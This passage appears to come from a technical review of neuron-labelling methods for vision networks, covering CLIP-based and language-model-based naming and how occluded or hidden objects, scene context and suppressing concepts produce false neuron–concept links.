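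*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON. FALCON takes images that strongly activate a neuron, crops them to the active region and uses CLIP to find the best-matching captions in LAION-400m, a huge collection of captioned images. It ranks the words in those captions, then repeats the search with images that look similar but activate the neuron only weakly, and removes any words that both searches produce. For example, if the strongly activating images yield "cat", "carton" and "box", and pictures of cats on sofas yield "cat" and "sofa", FALCON removes "cat" and keeps "carton" and "box".

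FALCON either keeps a word or deletes it entirely, so if one of the weakly activating pictures happens to contain a wooden box, "box" is deleted as well. Bouanani and colleagues call the method brittle because a word may be partly right, and removing it can leave a worse description. FALCON also skips neurons that fail its criteria for being explainable, for example because too few images activate them strongly. Only about 20% of neurons pass, and for the rest FALCON looks for groups of neurons that are active together. These criteria avoid many doubtful names but leave most single neurons unnamed.

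Bouanani and colleagues replace deletion with subtraction. They start from SemanticLens, a method that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. It averages the CLIP vectors of about 30 strongly activating crops and picks the phrase whose vector lies closest to the average, or no phrase if none is close enough. Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) adds a partner for each strongly activating image, namely the most similar image on which the neuron's activation is below its mean. With u as the vector of the active image and w as that of its partner, both of length 1, CSP calculates

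v = u − γ(u · w)w

where u · w is the cosine of the angle between them and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove.

Suppose "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular directions, the active image is 0.6 carton plus 0.8 cat, and its partner is pure cat. With γ = 0, the label is "cat" because 0.8 is larger than 0.6. With γ = 0.5, the cat part shrinks to 0.4 and the label becomes "carton". With γ = 1, the cat part falls to zero.

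In experiments, CSP corrected a label from "spider" to "spider web" for a neuron that is also active on a web without a spider. One measure of label quality was how strongly pictures generated from the label activated the neuron. CSP's labels scored 6% higher than CLIP-Dissect's and 14% higher than SemanticLens's. On real photos, the gain over CLIP-Dissect nearly disappears. With the standard word list, the correlation between a neuron's activations and how well its label fits each image was 0.242 for CSP and 0.237 for CLIP-Dissect. A method that fits labels to the whole range of activations reached 0.276, though its training objective resembles this measure.

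Subtraction can also remove what the neuron does respond to. For an elephant neuron, the partner images showed other animals from the same habitat. With γ = 1, CSP removed so much of what animals have in common that the label changed from "elephant" to "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant". The problem was worse on close-up photos of skin lesions, where active images and their partners had an average similarity of 0.96. When the candidate labels were only the eight diagnoses in the dataset, CSP with γ = 1 had a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for SemanticLens, which subtracts no partner images. After a language model added more specific candidate labels, γ = 0.5 gave the best result in that experiment. No single γ suits every neuron, because the right value depends on how much the partner images share with the true concept.

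### Descriptions written by language models

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, which generates descriptions of neurons rather than choosing from existing words or captions, as CLIP-Dissect and FALCON do. The method adds crops of the most active regions to the probing dataset, then selects the images and crops that activate the neuron most. BLIP, an image-captioning model, describes each one, and the language model GPT-3.5 condenses these captions into five candidate descriptions. To choose among them, the method generates ten pictures from each candidate and compares how strongly the pictures activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the original top images.

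Free text can express combinations that a list of single words lacks, such as "swimming shark". In a survey by Bai and colleagues, crowd workers picked the description from the team's method as the best more than twice as often as the one from the strongest competing method. But a summary that has to cover every caption tends to be vague, as when the captions mention a robin, a squirrel and a parrot on branches. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) cite "various perched creatures" as a typical output. They attribute such phrases to the crops, which often remove so much of the scene that the captioning model has little to describe. A rater who sees only the top images would struggle to fault such a phrase, because it is true of all of them.

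Describe-and-Dissect writes its candidates once. LINE uses the activations to improve them:

1. Measure the neuron's average activation on 50 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Put the five best class names and five random ones on a scoreboard.
2. Ask a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to propose a new concept of one to three words in the light of the scores so far.
3. Generate five pictures of the concept and use the neuron's average activation on them as its score.
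4. Add the concept to the scoreboard and return to step 2, ten times in all.
5. Ask the language model for a concept that covers the best three, score it too, and return the highest-scoring concept on the board.

For one neuron, the scoreboard began with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop then produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than the initial names. The last step produced "table-based exercise", which scored lower, so "weightlifting" remained the label.

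Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect on 100 neurons from each of six networks. Their main measure, taken from the benchmark *CoSy*, is the AUC with which a neuron's activation separates generated pictures of its label from ordinary photos. They also correlated the neuron's activations on real photos with the scores that SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, gives those photos for the label. The table also gives averages for the four convolutional networks alone, because a bug in Describe-and-Dissect's code affected its results on the other two.

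| | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all six networks | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| AUC, four convolutional networks | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Correlation, all six networks | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Correlation, four convolutional networks | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.058 |

LINE has a much higher AUC than the other methods, but the benchmark is biased in its favour. LINE chooses labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron, and the AUC measures almost the same thing with the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC dropped but stayed above the others. The correlation metric uses no generated pictures, and by that measure LINE and Describe-and-Dissect score about the same on the convolutional networks. All the correlations are tiny, so even the best labels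 predict very little of how a neuron's activation varies from photo to photo.

The language model wrote LINE's winning label for only 25% of the neurons. The other 75% of the labels were ImageNet class names, the same vocabulary that INVERT used in this comparison. LINE's advantage over INVERT therefore probably comes mostly from using generated pictures to choose among known names, and less from inventing new ones.

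The loop can also miss concepts or mislabel neurons. It always follows the highest activation, so for a neuron that responds to cats and car fronts, it may refine one and never explore the other. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting several entries from the scoreboard. The result also depends on the starting names. For a neuron linked to graduation clothes, none of the initial ImageNet names was related, and LINE never found the concept. Since a generated picture of a car usually includes a road, a road neuron can still end up with the label "car".

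### Surroundings that raise the score

Every method that relies on CLIP scores assumes that an image scores higher for a concept when the concept is visible. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for concept bottleneck models, classifiers that score an image for a set of concepts and then choose a class from those scores alone. Such a classifier might recognise a fox by its "tail" and "paws".

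They took a part that one class has and another lacks, and compared the average CLIP scores for that part on three groups of images: the first class with the part visible, the first class with the part not visible, and the second class. They repeated this for many combinations in three datasets, covering everyday objects (ImageNet), architecture (MonumAI) and birds (CUB).

| | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
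|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |

The failure rate is how often the images without the part had a higher average score than those with it, and guessing would give 50%. On ImageNet, the score rises by 0.17 when the part is visible and by 4.36 when the object is of a kind that has the part. For birds, whether the part is visible makes no difference. A high score for "paw" mostly means that the picture shows an animal with paws, whether or not the paws are visible. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that images without the part are more often close-ups, which tend to score higher, so the comparison somewhat overstates the problem. Parts are also a hard case, and the failure rate may well be lower for whole objects such as cars.

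For naming neurons, an error like this is worse than random noise because it removes evidence against a false link. The road neuron from earlier has a concept share of 60% for "car" with hand labels. If CLIP scores half of the empty roads as highly as roads with cars, the apparent share rises to 80%.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also propose a correction called CHILI. It applies to versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which combine information from different patches. The final image vector is, apart from a small remainder, a sum of contributions from every patch, head and layer. The CLIP score is therefore a sum too, and each head has a map of how much each patch added to the score. CHILI works on these maps:

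1. Smooth each map with a median filter, which removes isolated spikes. Vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in a few patches, and those spikes say nothing about where an object is.
2. Compare each head's map with hand-drawn outlines of the concept on a set of training images. Heads whose maps usually overlap the outlines get a weight w close to 1, and the others a weight close to 0.
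3. Count w times each head's contribution as the object part of the score, and 1 − w times it as the context part.

If a head with a weight of 0.8 adds 6 to a score and a head with a weight of 0.1 adds 4, the object part is 0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.2 and the context part is the remaining 4.8. This split is crude because it depends on how a head usually behaves. A head that usually responds to objects still counts mostly as "object" on a picture where it responds to the background.

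The correction helps a little. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured how well each score separates images with the part from images of the same class without it, again as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| | Full CLIP score | Object part only |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 |
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 |

The score improved, but with an AUC of 0.6 it is still a poor detector. Outlines of object parts on ImageNet also improved slightly, from an average IoU of 46.2% to 47.7%. Using only the object part lowered the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model by less than one percentage point on each dataset, for instance from 73.6% to 72.8% on ImageNet. Kazmierczak and colleagues did not use CHILI to name neurons, so it is unknown whether it would prevent false links. CHILI also needs hand-drawn outlines to set the weights, which is some of the manual work that using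 CLIP was supposed to avoid.

### When to prefer these methods to labelled images

Accuracy alone is little reason to abandon existing labels. In the comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues, CLIP-Dissect with its dictionary and INVERT with ImageNet labels had nearly the same overall AUC. Image–text models are faster and cover more concepts, so they suit a first pass over thousands of neurons, or a network whose neurons may respond to things that no dataset has labels for. For example, CLIP-Dissect proposed "purple" and "green", which are not among ImageNet's class labels.

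Labelled images are better for distinguishing an object from its usual setting, or for checking a small part of an object, because CLIP scores are weakest in these cases. They are also safer in specialised fields. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP may not work on astronomical images. Bouanani and colleagues found that ordinary captioning models described skin lesions in generic, non-medical terms, so they had to switch to a version of CLIP trained on skin images and a stronger language model.

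The two approaches also combine well, because an image–text model can narrow 20,000 words down to a few candidates per neuron, and people then need to label images only for those. The most useful images to label are the ones that CLIP is likely to get wrong, such as roads without cars for a neuron that it has linked to "car". An object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds, could do some of this labelling, though it also makes errors when objects are partly hidden.

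## How hidden and partly hidden objects produce false links

Most image networks receive only the pixels of one picture. If a cereal box completely hides a mug, the picture is the same, apart from shadows and reflections, as it would be without the mug. Every neuron then has the same activation in both cases, so no neuron can respond to the hidden mug. If the data still links a neuron to "mug", the neuron must be responding to something visible, such as the box, the rest of the kitchen or, when the mug is only partly hidden, a handle that sticks out. The remedy depends on which of these the neuron responds to.

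### Labels for objects that nobody can see

A simulator builds each picture from a list of objects and their positions, which researchers can use as ready-made labels. But the list includes objects hidden behind others, as can tags that describe a whole scene, such as "kitchen, kettle, mug". If a neuron responds to the object in front, its response also matches the label for the hidden object, which creates a false link between the two.

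Suppose a simulated kitchen gives 1,000 pictures. Cereal boxes appear in 250 of them, and in 200 of those a mug stands out of sight behind the box. Another 100 pictures show a mug in plain view and no cereal box. One neuron responds only to cereal boxes and another only to mugs. Their scores for the concept "mug" are:

| | Cereal-box neuron | Mug neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Concept share, all listed mugs | 200/250 = 80% | 100/100 = 100% |
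| Response rate, all listed mugs | 200/300 = 67% | 100/300 = 33% |
| IoU, all listed mugs | 200/350 = 57% | 100/300 = 33% |
| IoU, visible mugs only | 0% | 100% |

With the simulator's list, the false link scores higher than the true one. An IoU cutoff of 40% would accept the cereal-box neuron as a mug detector and reject the real mug detector. If "cereal box" is also on the list of concepts, it fits the cereal-box neuron perfectly and replaces "mug", but the mug neuron's correct name still scores only 33%.

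Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues matched neurons to simulator facts of this kind in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022). Their agents learned to walk to a named object, such as a bowl, in the simulated rooms of AI2-THOR. A recurrent layer of 512 units carried information from one step to the next. The researchers trained a decision-tree model to predict facts about the scene from these units. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to find the units that contributed most. Unit 10 stood out for the fact "target visible". In their example, its activation was negative when the bowl was about 3 metres ahead and positive when it was about 1 metre ahead.

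Dwivedi and colleagues took their visibility label from the agent's success condition, which requires the target to be visible and within 1 metre. They recorded the share of pixels the target covers separately, because a target can be in the frame but too far away to meet that condition. A bowl in plain view at 3 metres therefore seems to count as not visible, and unit 10, one of the neurons they measured, may respond to nearness or to a large object in the picture.

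Fixing the ten most relevant target units at their average values made the agent's routes far less efficient, while doing the same to 50 random units had little effect. This is good evidence that the agent uses those ten units, but it doesn't show what they respond to. The experiment also did not test labels for hidden objects. Recurrent units would complicate such a test, because they can still respond to a bowl that the agent saw a few steps earlier.

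Labels for photographs can also describe parts that are hidden. CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, includes one annotator's judgement of which attributes each photo shows. Researchers usually work with a processed version that takes a majority vote for each species and gives every photo of that species the same labels. A bird whose legs are hidden by tall grass is therefore still labelled with a leg colour. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of labels and found that they agree on only about 82% of photo-concept pairs. Agreement rises to just 84% for the judgements that the annotators were surest of.

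Hidden parts explain some of the disagreement, which is worse for wings and tails, parts that are often out of sight. But the vote also erases real differences, such as those between males and females, and the annotators made mistakes. For example, some marked body and tail concepts in photos that show only a head. The 18% is therefore only an upper limit on how often the species labels wrongly list an unseen part.

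### Labels from object detectors

A model that labels objects from the image alone should avoid this problem, since it has no list of hidden objects to copy. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses such a model to produce the masks, a segmentation model that outlines whatever a phrase names. A beam search then looks for the best logical formula for each neuron. The quality of the links depends on whether such models leave hidden objects unlabelled.

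*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested three models that find objects from a text query. In simulated tabletop scenes, a wall of 3, 6, 9 or 12 food items stood between the camera and a target, which was a soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce. Each combination of target and number of items had 25 random scenes. The target counted as visible if the simulator found at least 40 of its pixels showing. It was visible in every scene with 3 or 6 items, in 67% of scenes with 9 and in 12% of scenes with 12.

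| | Grounding DINO | OWLv2 | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of confidence with visibility | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Average confidence, 3 items in front | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Average confidence, 12 items in front | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Confident detections on the target, 3 items | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Confident detections on the target, 12 items | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Grounding DINO's confidence does not indicate whether the target is visible. With 12 items in front of it, the target was hidden in 88% of scenes, and the detector's confidence still exceeded its usual threshold in 91% of those. OWLv2's confidence, however, falls as the target becomes hidden, so a stricter threshold would remove some false labels. It would also remove true ones, because the scores of visible and hidden targets overlap. With the threshold low enough to keep 95% of the visible targets, OWLv2 still returned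 a detection in 95% of the scenes with 12 items.

Clutter caused the opposite error. When the items stood in a ring around the target instead of in front of it, the target stayed visible in all but one scene. Yet Grounding DINO found it in fewer scenes as the ring grew, falling from 100% to about 40%. Such missing labels lower the scores of true links, because the neuron is active on pictures that the detector marked as lacking the concept.

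These results come from tests of labellers, not neurons, and how far they apply to neurons depends on the concept. According to He, the misplaced boxes lay on distractors of the same category. If another milk carton stands in front of the target, "milk carton" is still a correct label for the picture, even though the detector found the wrong carton. The label is false only if the detector labelled a different product as milk. This kind of error probably occurred in a larger test with nine products. Cream cheese was never visible from the fixed camera, yet the detector's average confidence for it was about 0.60, compared with about 0.39 for ketchup, which was visible in 88% of its scenes. Unless other packs of cream cheese were among the distractors, the detector must have labelled something else as cream cheese.

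Partly hidden objects are more likely to cause errors in masks than in labels for whole pictures. In 138 frames of real video, the object that annotators had tracked showed less than 30% of its usual area. Grounding DINO returned a detection in 99% of these frames, and 94% of those boxes missed the object. A whole-picture label such as "dog" could still be right, because part of the dog may be in view, but a mask made from the misplaced box would link "dog" to any neuron that responds to what the box contains.

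### Surroundings that reveal the object

False links can form even when the labels are correct. In photos of desks, a computer mouse nearly always lies beside a keyboard, so a network that learns to recognise mice does better if it also uses the keyboard, especially when the mouse is small or half covered by paper. One of its neurons may come to respond to the right-hand end of a keyboard. That neuron then gets the name "mouse" from accurate labels, just as the water neuron got the name "waterbird".

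A picture of a desk where a stack of paper hides the mouse could expose the error, because the neuron stays active even though the mouse isn't visible. If the labels accurately record what is visible, such pictures lower the concept share for "mouse". But if the labels come from a simulator's list of objects, which includes the hidden mouse, the same pictures count in favour of the link, so labelling hidden objects also conceals that the neuron responds to the surroundings.

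The bird photos show how much a network can infer about parts it cannot see. Saralajew and colleagues examined concept bottleneck models, whose outputs are given names such as "red legs" before training. As with a neuron named after training, the name implies that the unit responds to that feature. Two common designs matched the species-wide labels on about 95% of pairs, whereas a model that followed what the annotators saw in each photo would match them on only about 82%. Much of the difference probably comes from outputs that respond to the species as a whole and so indicate "red legs" even when the bird's legs are hidden in the grass. Some of it may instead come from annotators' mistakes, which a good model need not repeat.

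Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the picture each feature could depend on, and measured how well a simple classifier could recover the species from the concept outputs:

| Area that each feature depends on | Species recovered from concept outputs | Concept outputs that match the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 72% | 95.8% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
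| 9 by 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

Much of the information about species therefore came from outside a small patch. Shrinking the patch removes this information, but also makes it harder to recognise concepts that cover a larger area, such as a shape or a pattern. Networks with different patch sizes may also differ in other ways, so the table does not exactly isolate the effect of context.

Blurring gives more direct evidence. For one of the two common designs, the researchers blurred the part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's output fell on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by an average of 0.034, compared with about 0.017 when they blurred a random area. An output that responded to the part itself should have fallen much further. The blur was strong enough to change the predicted species in 19% of cases.

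An occluder can also affect the response to objects it does not touch. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an object out of one photo, pasted it at many positions in another and ran detectors on the combined images. They counted a position as affected if the boxes for the original objects overlapped those from the unaltered photo by less than half on average. Overall, 20.6% of positions were affected. Where the pasted object covered none of the original detections, 4.5% were. The detectors' final step, which discards overlapping boxes, may account for part of that 4.5%.

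In one photo tested by Rosenfeld and colleagues, a detector classified a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the detected box made no difference, but also blacking out the non-cat pixels inside it changed the answer to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise changed the answer to "dog". These tests examined whole detectors, so they show that surroundings change the output but don't identify the neurons responsible.

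Where a deep-layer neuron is active in a picture may not reliably show whether it responds to context, as an experiment in *Inference Dynamics* suggests. For each picture, the study made a second version without a particular cue, such as the water behind a bird, and kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the predicted class's score. It then ran the original picture through the network and, at one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the version without the cue. If the cue's effect still depended on that location, the replacement should lower the class score about as much as removing the cue from the picture did.

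The replacement had an effect in early layers but little effect from some later layer onwards. This loss of effect lasted over several layers in 86% to 93% of pairs, depending on the dataset and network, and its median starting point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information about the water had apparently spread to other positions, including the bird's. A deep neuron can therefore be active at the bird's position because of the water around it.

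The experiment in *Inference Dynamics* removes the activations at a cue's location but leaves the cue in the original picture. The paper's subtitle describes classifiers that keep using cues "after they are removed", but this does not mean that the networks retain information about objects no longer in the picture. The study tests whole classifiers layer by layer, so it does not identify which neurons carry the information that has spread beyond the cue's location. CHILI, which separates object from context in CLIP scores, weights each part of the network by where it usually responds, so this spreading may affect it too.

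### An occluder that covers a suppressing concept

Some neurons respond to one thing unless another is present. For example, a neuron that helps to recognise Border Collies might gain 3 in activation from long fur and lose 2.5 from the face of a Leonberger, another long-haired breed. The neuron counts as active above 1. A Leonberger in full view gives 0.5, so the neuron is inactive. If a frisbee hides the dog's face, the activation rises to 3 and the neuron becomes active, even though it does not respond to frisbees.

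In a set of 100 Leonberger photos, 20 of them with a frisbee over the face, the neuron is active on exactly those 20. "Frisbee" then has a concept share and a response rate of 100%. If 50 photos of Border Collies without frisbees are added, the neuron is active on all of them too, and the concept share falls to 20/70, or 29%. The false link therefore appears only when the probing dataset has few pictures in which the suppressing concept is absent rather than hidden.

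*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that encode the absence of a concept, defined as neurons whose activation falls when the concept is added to a picture. A network can form such a neuron by combining a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept with a source of positive activation, which may be another concept or a constant. One of the paper's examples involves Border Collies and Leonbergers.

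One experiment tested how common suppression is, using the 100 ImageNet pictures that most activated each channel in the last layer of a network. A 48 by 48 pixel patch was pasted into a random corner of each picture, and the channel's average activation was measured again. The patches were either random or the ones that had given the channel its highest or lowest activation.

| | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
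|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating patch | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating patch | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered activation significantly more than random patches did in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. The effect was much weaker in two middle layers of ResNet-50. These results are strong evidence about individual neurons, and the comparison with random patches rules out the possibility that any foreign patch would have the same effect. The counts are weaker evidence of how much suppression matters in ordinary pictures, because the experiment used the most suppressive patches that could be found.

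A formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" describes where the neuron's activation and the concept blue fail to overlap. It is not evidence that blue lowers the activation. In the same experiment, Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concept after NOT, and the activation fell hardly any further than with random patches, from 2.53 to 2.51 in VGG19.

The frisbee example also depends on hiding a suppressing concept to raise a neuron's activation, which nobody seems to have tested. Hesse and colleagues added suppressing concepts to pictures, whereas an occluder covers one that is already there. Covering a suppressing concept should have the opposite effect to adding one, but an occluder also covers things that activate the neuron. Random patches lowered the average activation in VGG19 by about 10%, so the gain from hiding the suppressing concept has to exceed this kind of loss.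 The 100 pictures for each channel could hardly have shown a gain, because a picture that strongly activates a neuron is unlikely to contain much that suppresses it. False links of this kind are therefore plausible, but their frequency is unknown.

Heatmaps will not reliably reveal these false links either. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) measured how much of the strongest activation fell on stripes drawn across objects. It used Grad-CAM++, which combines all the channels of a layer into one map according to their influence on the predicted class, and counted roughly the top 20% of each map. In the last layer of ResNet-101, about 50% of this activation fell on the stripes, compared with about 25% in a middle layer. In the last layer of a vision transformer, the share was 56% to 65%, depending on the colour of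 the stripes.

If the stripes covered about half the area, as the setting of 0.5 suggests, activation scattered at random would also give 50%. Maps in the last layer are also too coarse to separate a stripe from the gap beside it. The lower share in the middle layer suggests that activation there mostly avoids the stripes. But the figures for ResNet-101 come from only 18 pictures, and the maps describe whole layers. Even if a single neuron's map had a bright patch on an occluder, the neuron might be responding to the occluder, the map might be blurred, or the occluder might be covering something that suppresses the neuron.

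### One visible part that takes the name of the whole

In photos of dining rooms, chairs are usually pushed in under a table, which hides the seat and legs. Most pixels labeled "chair" then show the back, so a neuron that responds to chair backs is active wherever the labels mark a chair. In such photos, no method that only compares activations with labels can distinguish this neuron from one that responds to whole chairs.

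Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures with one chair in each. A chair in full view covers 100 pixels, 30 of which show its back, and a neuron is active on exactly those 30 pixels.

| | Pixels with the label "chair" | Active pixels | IoU for "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 chairs in full view | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Only the back visible in 90 pictures | 3,700 | 3,000 | 81% |

The label "chair back" would score 100% whether or not the rest of the chair is hidden, but many datasets don't include it. Hiding the rest of the chair raises the IoU for "chair" from 30% to 81%. Labelling the neuron "chair" is a milder error than labelling a cereal-box neuron "mug", because the neuron does respond to part of a chair. But it can still mislead anyone who expects the neuron to respond to a chair whose back is out of sight.

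The closest evidence again comes from the bird photos. Saralajew and colleagues took the model in which each feature depends on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels and found the highest-scoring patch for each concept. They then checked whether the patch was near the right part of the bird, meaning within 15% of the diagonal of a box around the bird. When the model was trained with species-wide labels, the patch was near the head for 80% of head concepts, but near the body for only 18% of body concepts. Outputs for bodies, wings and tails mostly depended on the head.

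Blurring parts of the photos confirmed that the outputs depended on the head. Concept scores, which run from −1 to 1 in this model, fell by an average of 0.755 when the researchers blurred the head and by 0.135 when they blurred other parts. According to the researchers, this happens because the head identifies the species best, and since all photos of a species have the same labels, the head also predicts the labels for every other part. Heads may also be visible more often than wings or tails, and the experiment did not separate these two possible causes. The localisation test used only photos in which the part was visible, so the outputs depended on the head even when the model could have used the correct part.

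Labeling each photo individually reduced the problem. The share near the right part rose to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but it was still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs, so accurate labels did not teach the model to find small parts. These results are for trained outputs, and nobody has shown how often the same problem occurs when researchers name neurons after training.

### Link errors at different visible fractions

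No published study seems to have measured how the rate of false links changes with the visible fraction, the share of an object's full area that is in view. The closest experiment, by He, recorded how detectors responded as a target was hidden behind more and more items, but not which links a naming method would have proposed from those responses.

These causes should produce different patterns of error as the visible fraction changes. Labels that list unseen objects cause errors when the visible fraction is zero or close to it, so requiring a minimum visible fraction would remove most of those errors. A neuron that responds to keyboards can be named "mouse" even if every mouse is in full view. A frisbee over a dog's face may leave 90% of the dog visible, and the activation still rises. Naming a part after the whole should be most common at intermediate fractions, where much of the object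 is out of sight but the same part always shows.

A useful experiment would record both how much of the object is visible and which parts are covered. Simulators make this feasible because they can render the same scene with or without the hidden object, and with the occluder moved.

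## Deciding when a hidden object counts as present

Before researchers can label a partly hidden car, they need to measure how much of it is visible and choose a cut-off below which it counts as barely visible. For images below the cut-off, they must decide whether to keep the label "present", change it to "absent", or exclude the image from the count. This choice can lead them to accept a false link between a neuron and a concept or reject a true one.

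### Computing the visible fraction

The visible fraction needs two masks of the same object. The visible mask marks the pixels where the object shows, and the full-object mask marks those it would cover if nothing stood in front of it:

visible fraction = pixels in the visible mask / pixels in the full-object mask

*Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator to determine when objects are hidden and what hides them, in videos where 6 to 36 objects fall, collide and hide one another. An object's full mask contains every pixel where a ray from the camera would hit the object if nothing else existed. An object counts as invisible when its occlusion fraction, which is 1 minus the visible fraction, reaches 95%. The main occluder is the object with the most visible pixels in front of the hidden one.

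Suppose a car would cover 2,000 pixels if nothing blocked it. A truck hides 1,700 of them and a lamp post hides 220, so 80 still show. The visible fraction is 80/2,000, or 4%. The car counts as invisible, and the truck is its main occluder.

The formula ignores some ways of being out of sight:

- A car seen from the front hides its own back seats and rear lights, but its visible fraction is still 100%. Van Hoorick and colleagues deliberately leave such self-occlusion out. A link to a part, such as "rear light", therefore needs separate masks for the part.
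- The masks end at the edge of the picture, so a car that is half outside the frame can also score 100%.
- The visible mask assigns each pixel to a single object. A fish behind the glass of a tank would count as hidden if the simulator gave those pixels to the tank.

An object can be inside another without being hidden. Van Hoorick and colleagues call an object contained when at least 75% of its bounding box lies inside another object's bounding box. An orange in a fruit bowl may meet that condition while in plain view, so labels for naming neurons should be based on the occlusion fraction instead.

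Measuring visibility by fraction and by pixel count can also give different results. Under He's cut-off of 40 visible pixels, a distant car that covers 30 pixels counts as hidden even with nothing in front of it. A bus that would cover 20,000 pixels if unobstructed counts as visible with 2% in view, because that 2% is 400 pixels. Both numbers are worth recording, since a neuron may stay inactive either because too little of the object shows or because the object is tiny.

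The 95% cut-off comes from a tracking study, which used it to determine when a program should point to the occluder instead of the target. We have no reason to expect neurons to stop responding at the same point. How easily an object can be recognized from its visible part also depends on the object. A giraffe's neck is enough to identify the animal, but a mug with its handle hidden may look like a bowl.

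### When only photographs exist

When a truck hides part of a car in an ordinary photograph, people can outline the visible part of the car but have to guess the rest, so they can't measure how much is hidden. Van Hoorick and colleagues conclude that accurate full masks of cluttered scenes are usually feasible only in simulation. For their real videos, an annotator chose key frames and outlined the target where all or most of it was visible. Where almost none of it was visible, the annotator outlined the frontmost occluder instead. These labels give a rough category of visibility and identify the occluder, but they don't give the fraction of the target that is hidden.

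It also works only because earlier frames showed the object before it disappeared. An annotator who sees a truck and no car in a single photograph will write "truck". Completely hidden objects are therefore mainly a problem for labels from simulators, videos and scene descriptions. When people label from the photographs alone, the hard cases are partly visible objects.

Networks have so far done poorly at predicting the full masks of fully hidden objects. Van Hoorick and colleagues trained a video network on their simulated scenes to outline both the target and its occluder. On new simulated videos, the average IoU for the target was 53% over all frames but only 17% over the frames in which it was fully hidden. The IoU for the occluder was much higher, at 71%, but it fell to between 30% and 35% on three sets of real videos.

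A more dependable method is to start with a photograph of an object in full view and paste something over it. In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) pasted cut-outs of other kinds of object onto photographs of cars, trains and other vehicles. They sorted the results by how much of the vehicle was covered (20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80%), estimating each vehicle's area using the 3D models that came with the photographs.

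Pasted pictures look odd, though, and a network may respond to the oddness. In one example, a network mistook a monkey for a person when a pasted guitar covered part of it, and mistook the guitar for a bird. Pasting also breaks up natural pairings, such as trucks in front of cars. This helps show what a neuron responds to, but it means the pictures cannot be used to estimate how often such pairings cause false links in ordinary data.

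### Keep, count as absent or leave out

If nobody edits a simulator's object list or a scene description, a hidden object keeps its label. The label then counts in favour of a link between the hidden object and whatever stands in front of it, as with the mug behind the cereal box.

*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) applies a strict rule that counts hidden objects as absent. It names patterns of activity in the human brain rather than neurons in a network, but the procedure is similar. It finds the photographs that go with the strongest response and looks for a concept they share. For each photograph, CLIP shortlists 300 of about 1,300 concepts, and a model that can answer questions about pictures then judges each one true or false. This model is told to answer "false" if the object is too small, too occluded or too far in the background to be sure. Every "true" answer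 goes through a second, stricter check, which also rejects partial evidence and guesses from context.

Asking a model whether the object is recognisable requires no full-object mask, so it works on any photograph. Recognisability is also arguably closer to what matters than a percentage. But nobody can tell afterwards what visible fraction the model required, and it may have required more for mugs than for giraffes. The model also may not follow the instruction. Wasserman and colleagues acknowledge that labels made this way can be noisy, and the detectors in He's experiment often reported targets that were completely hidden.

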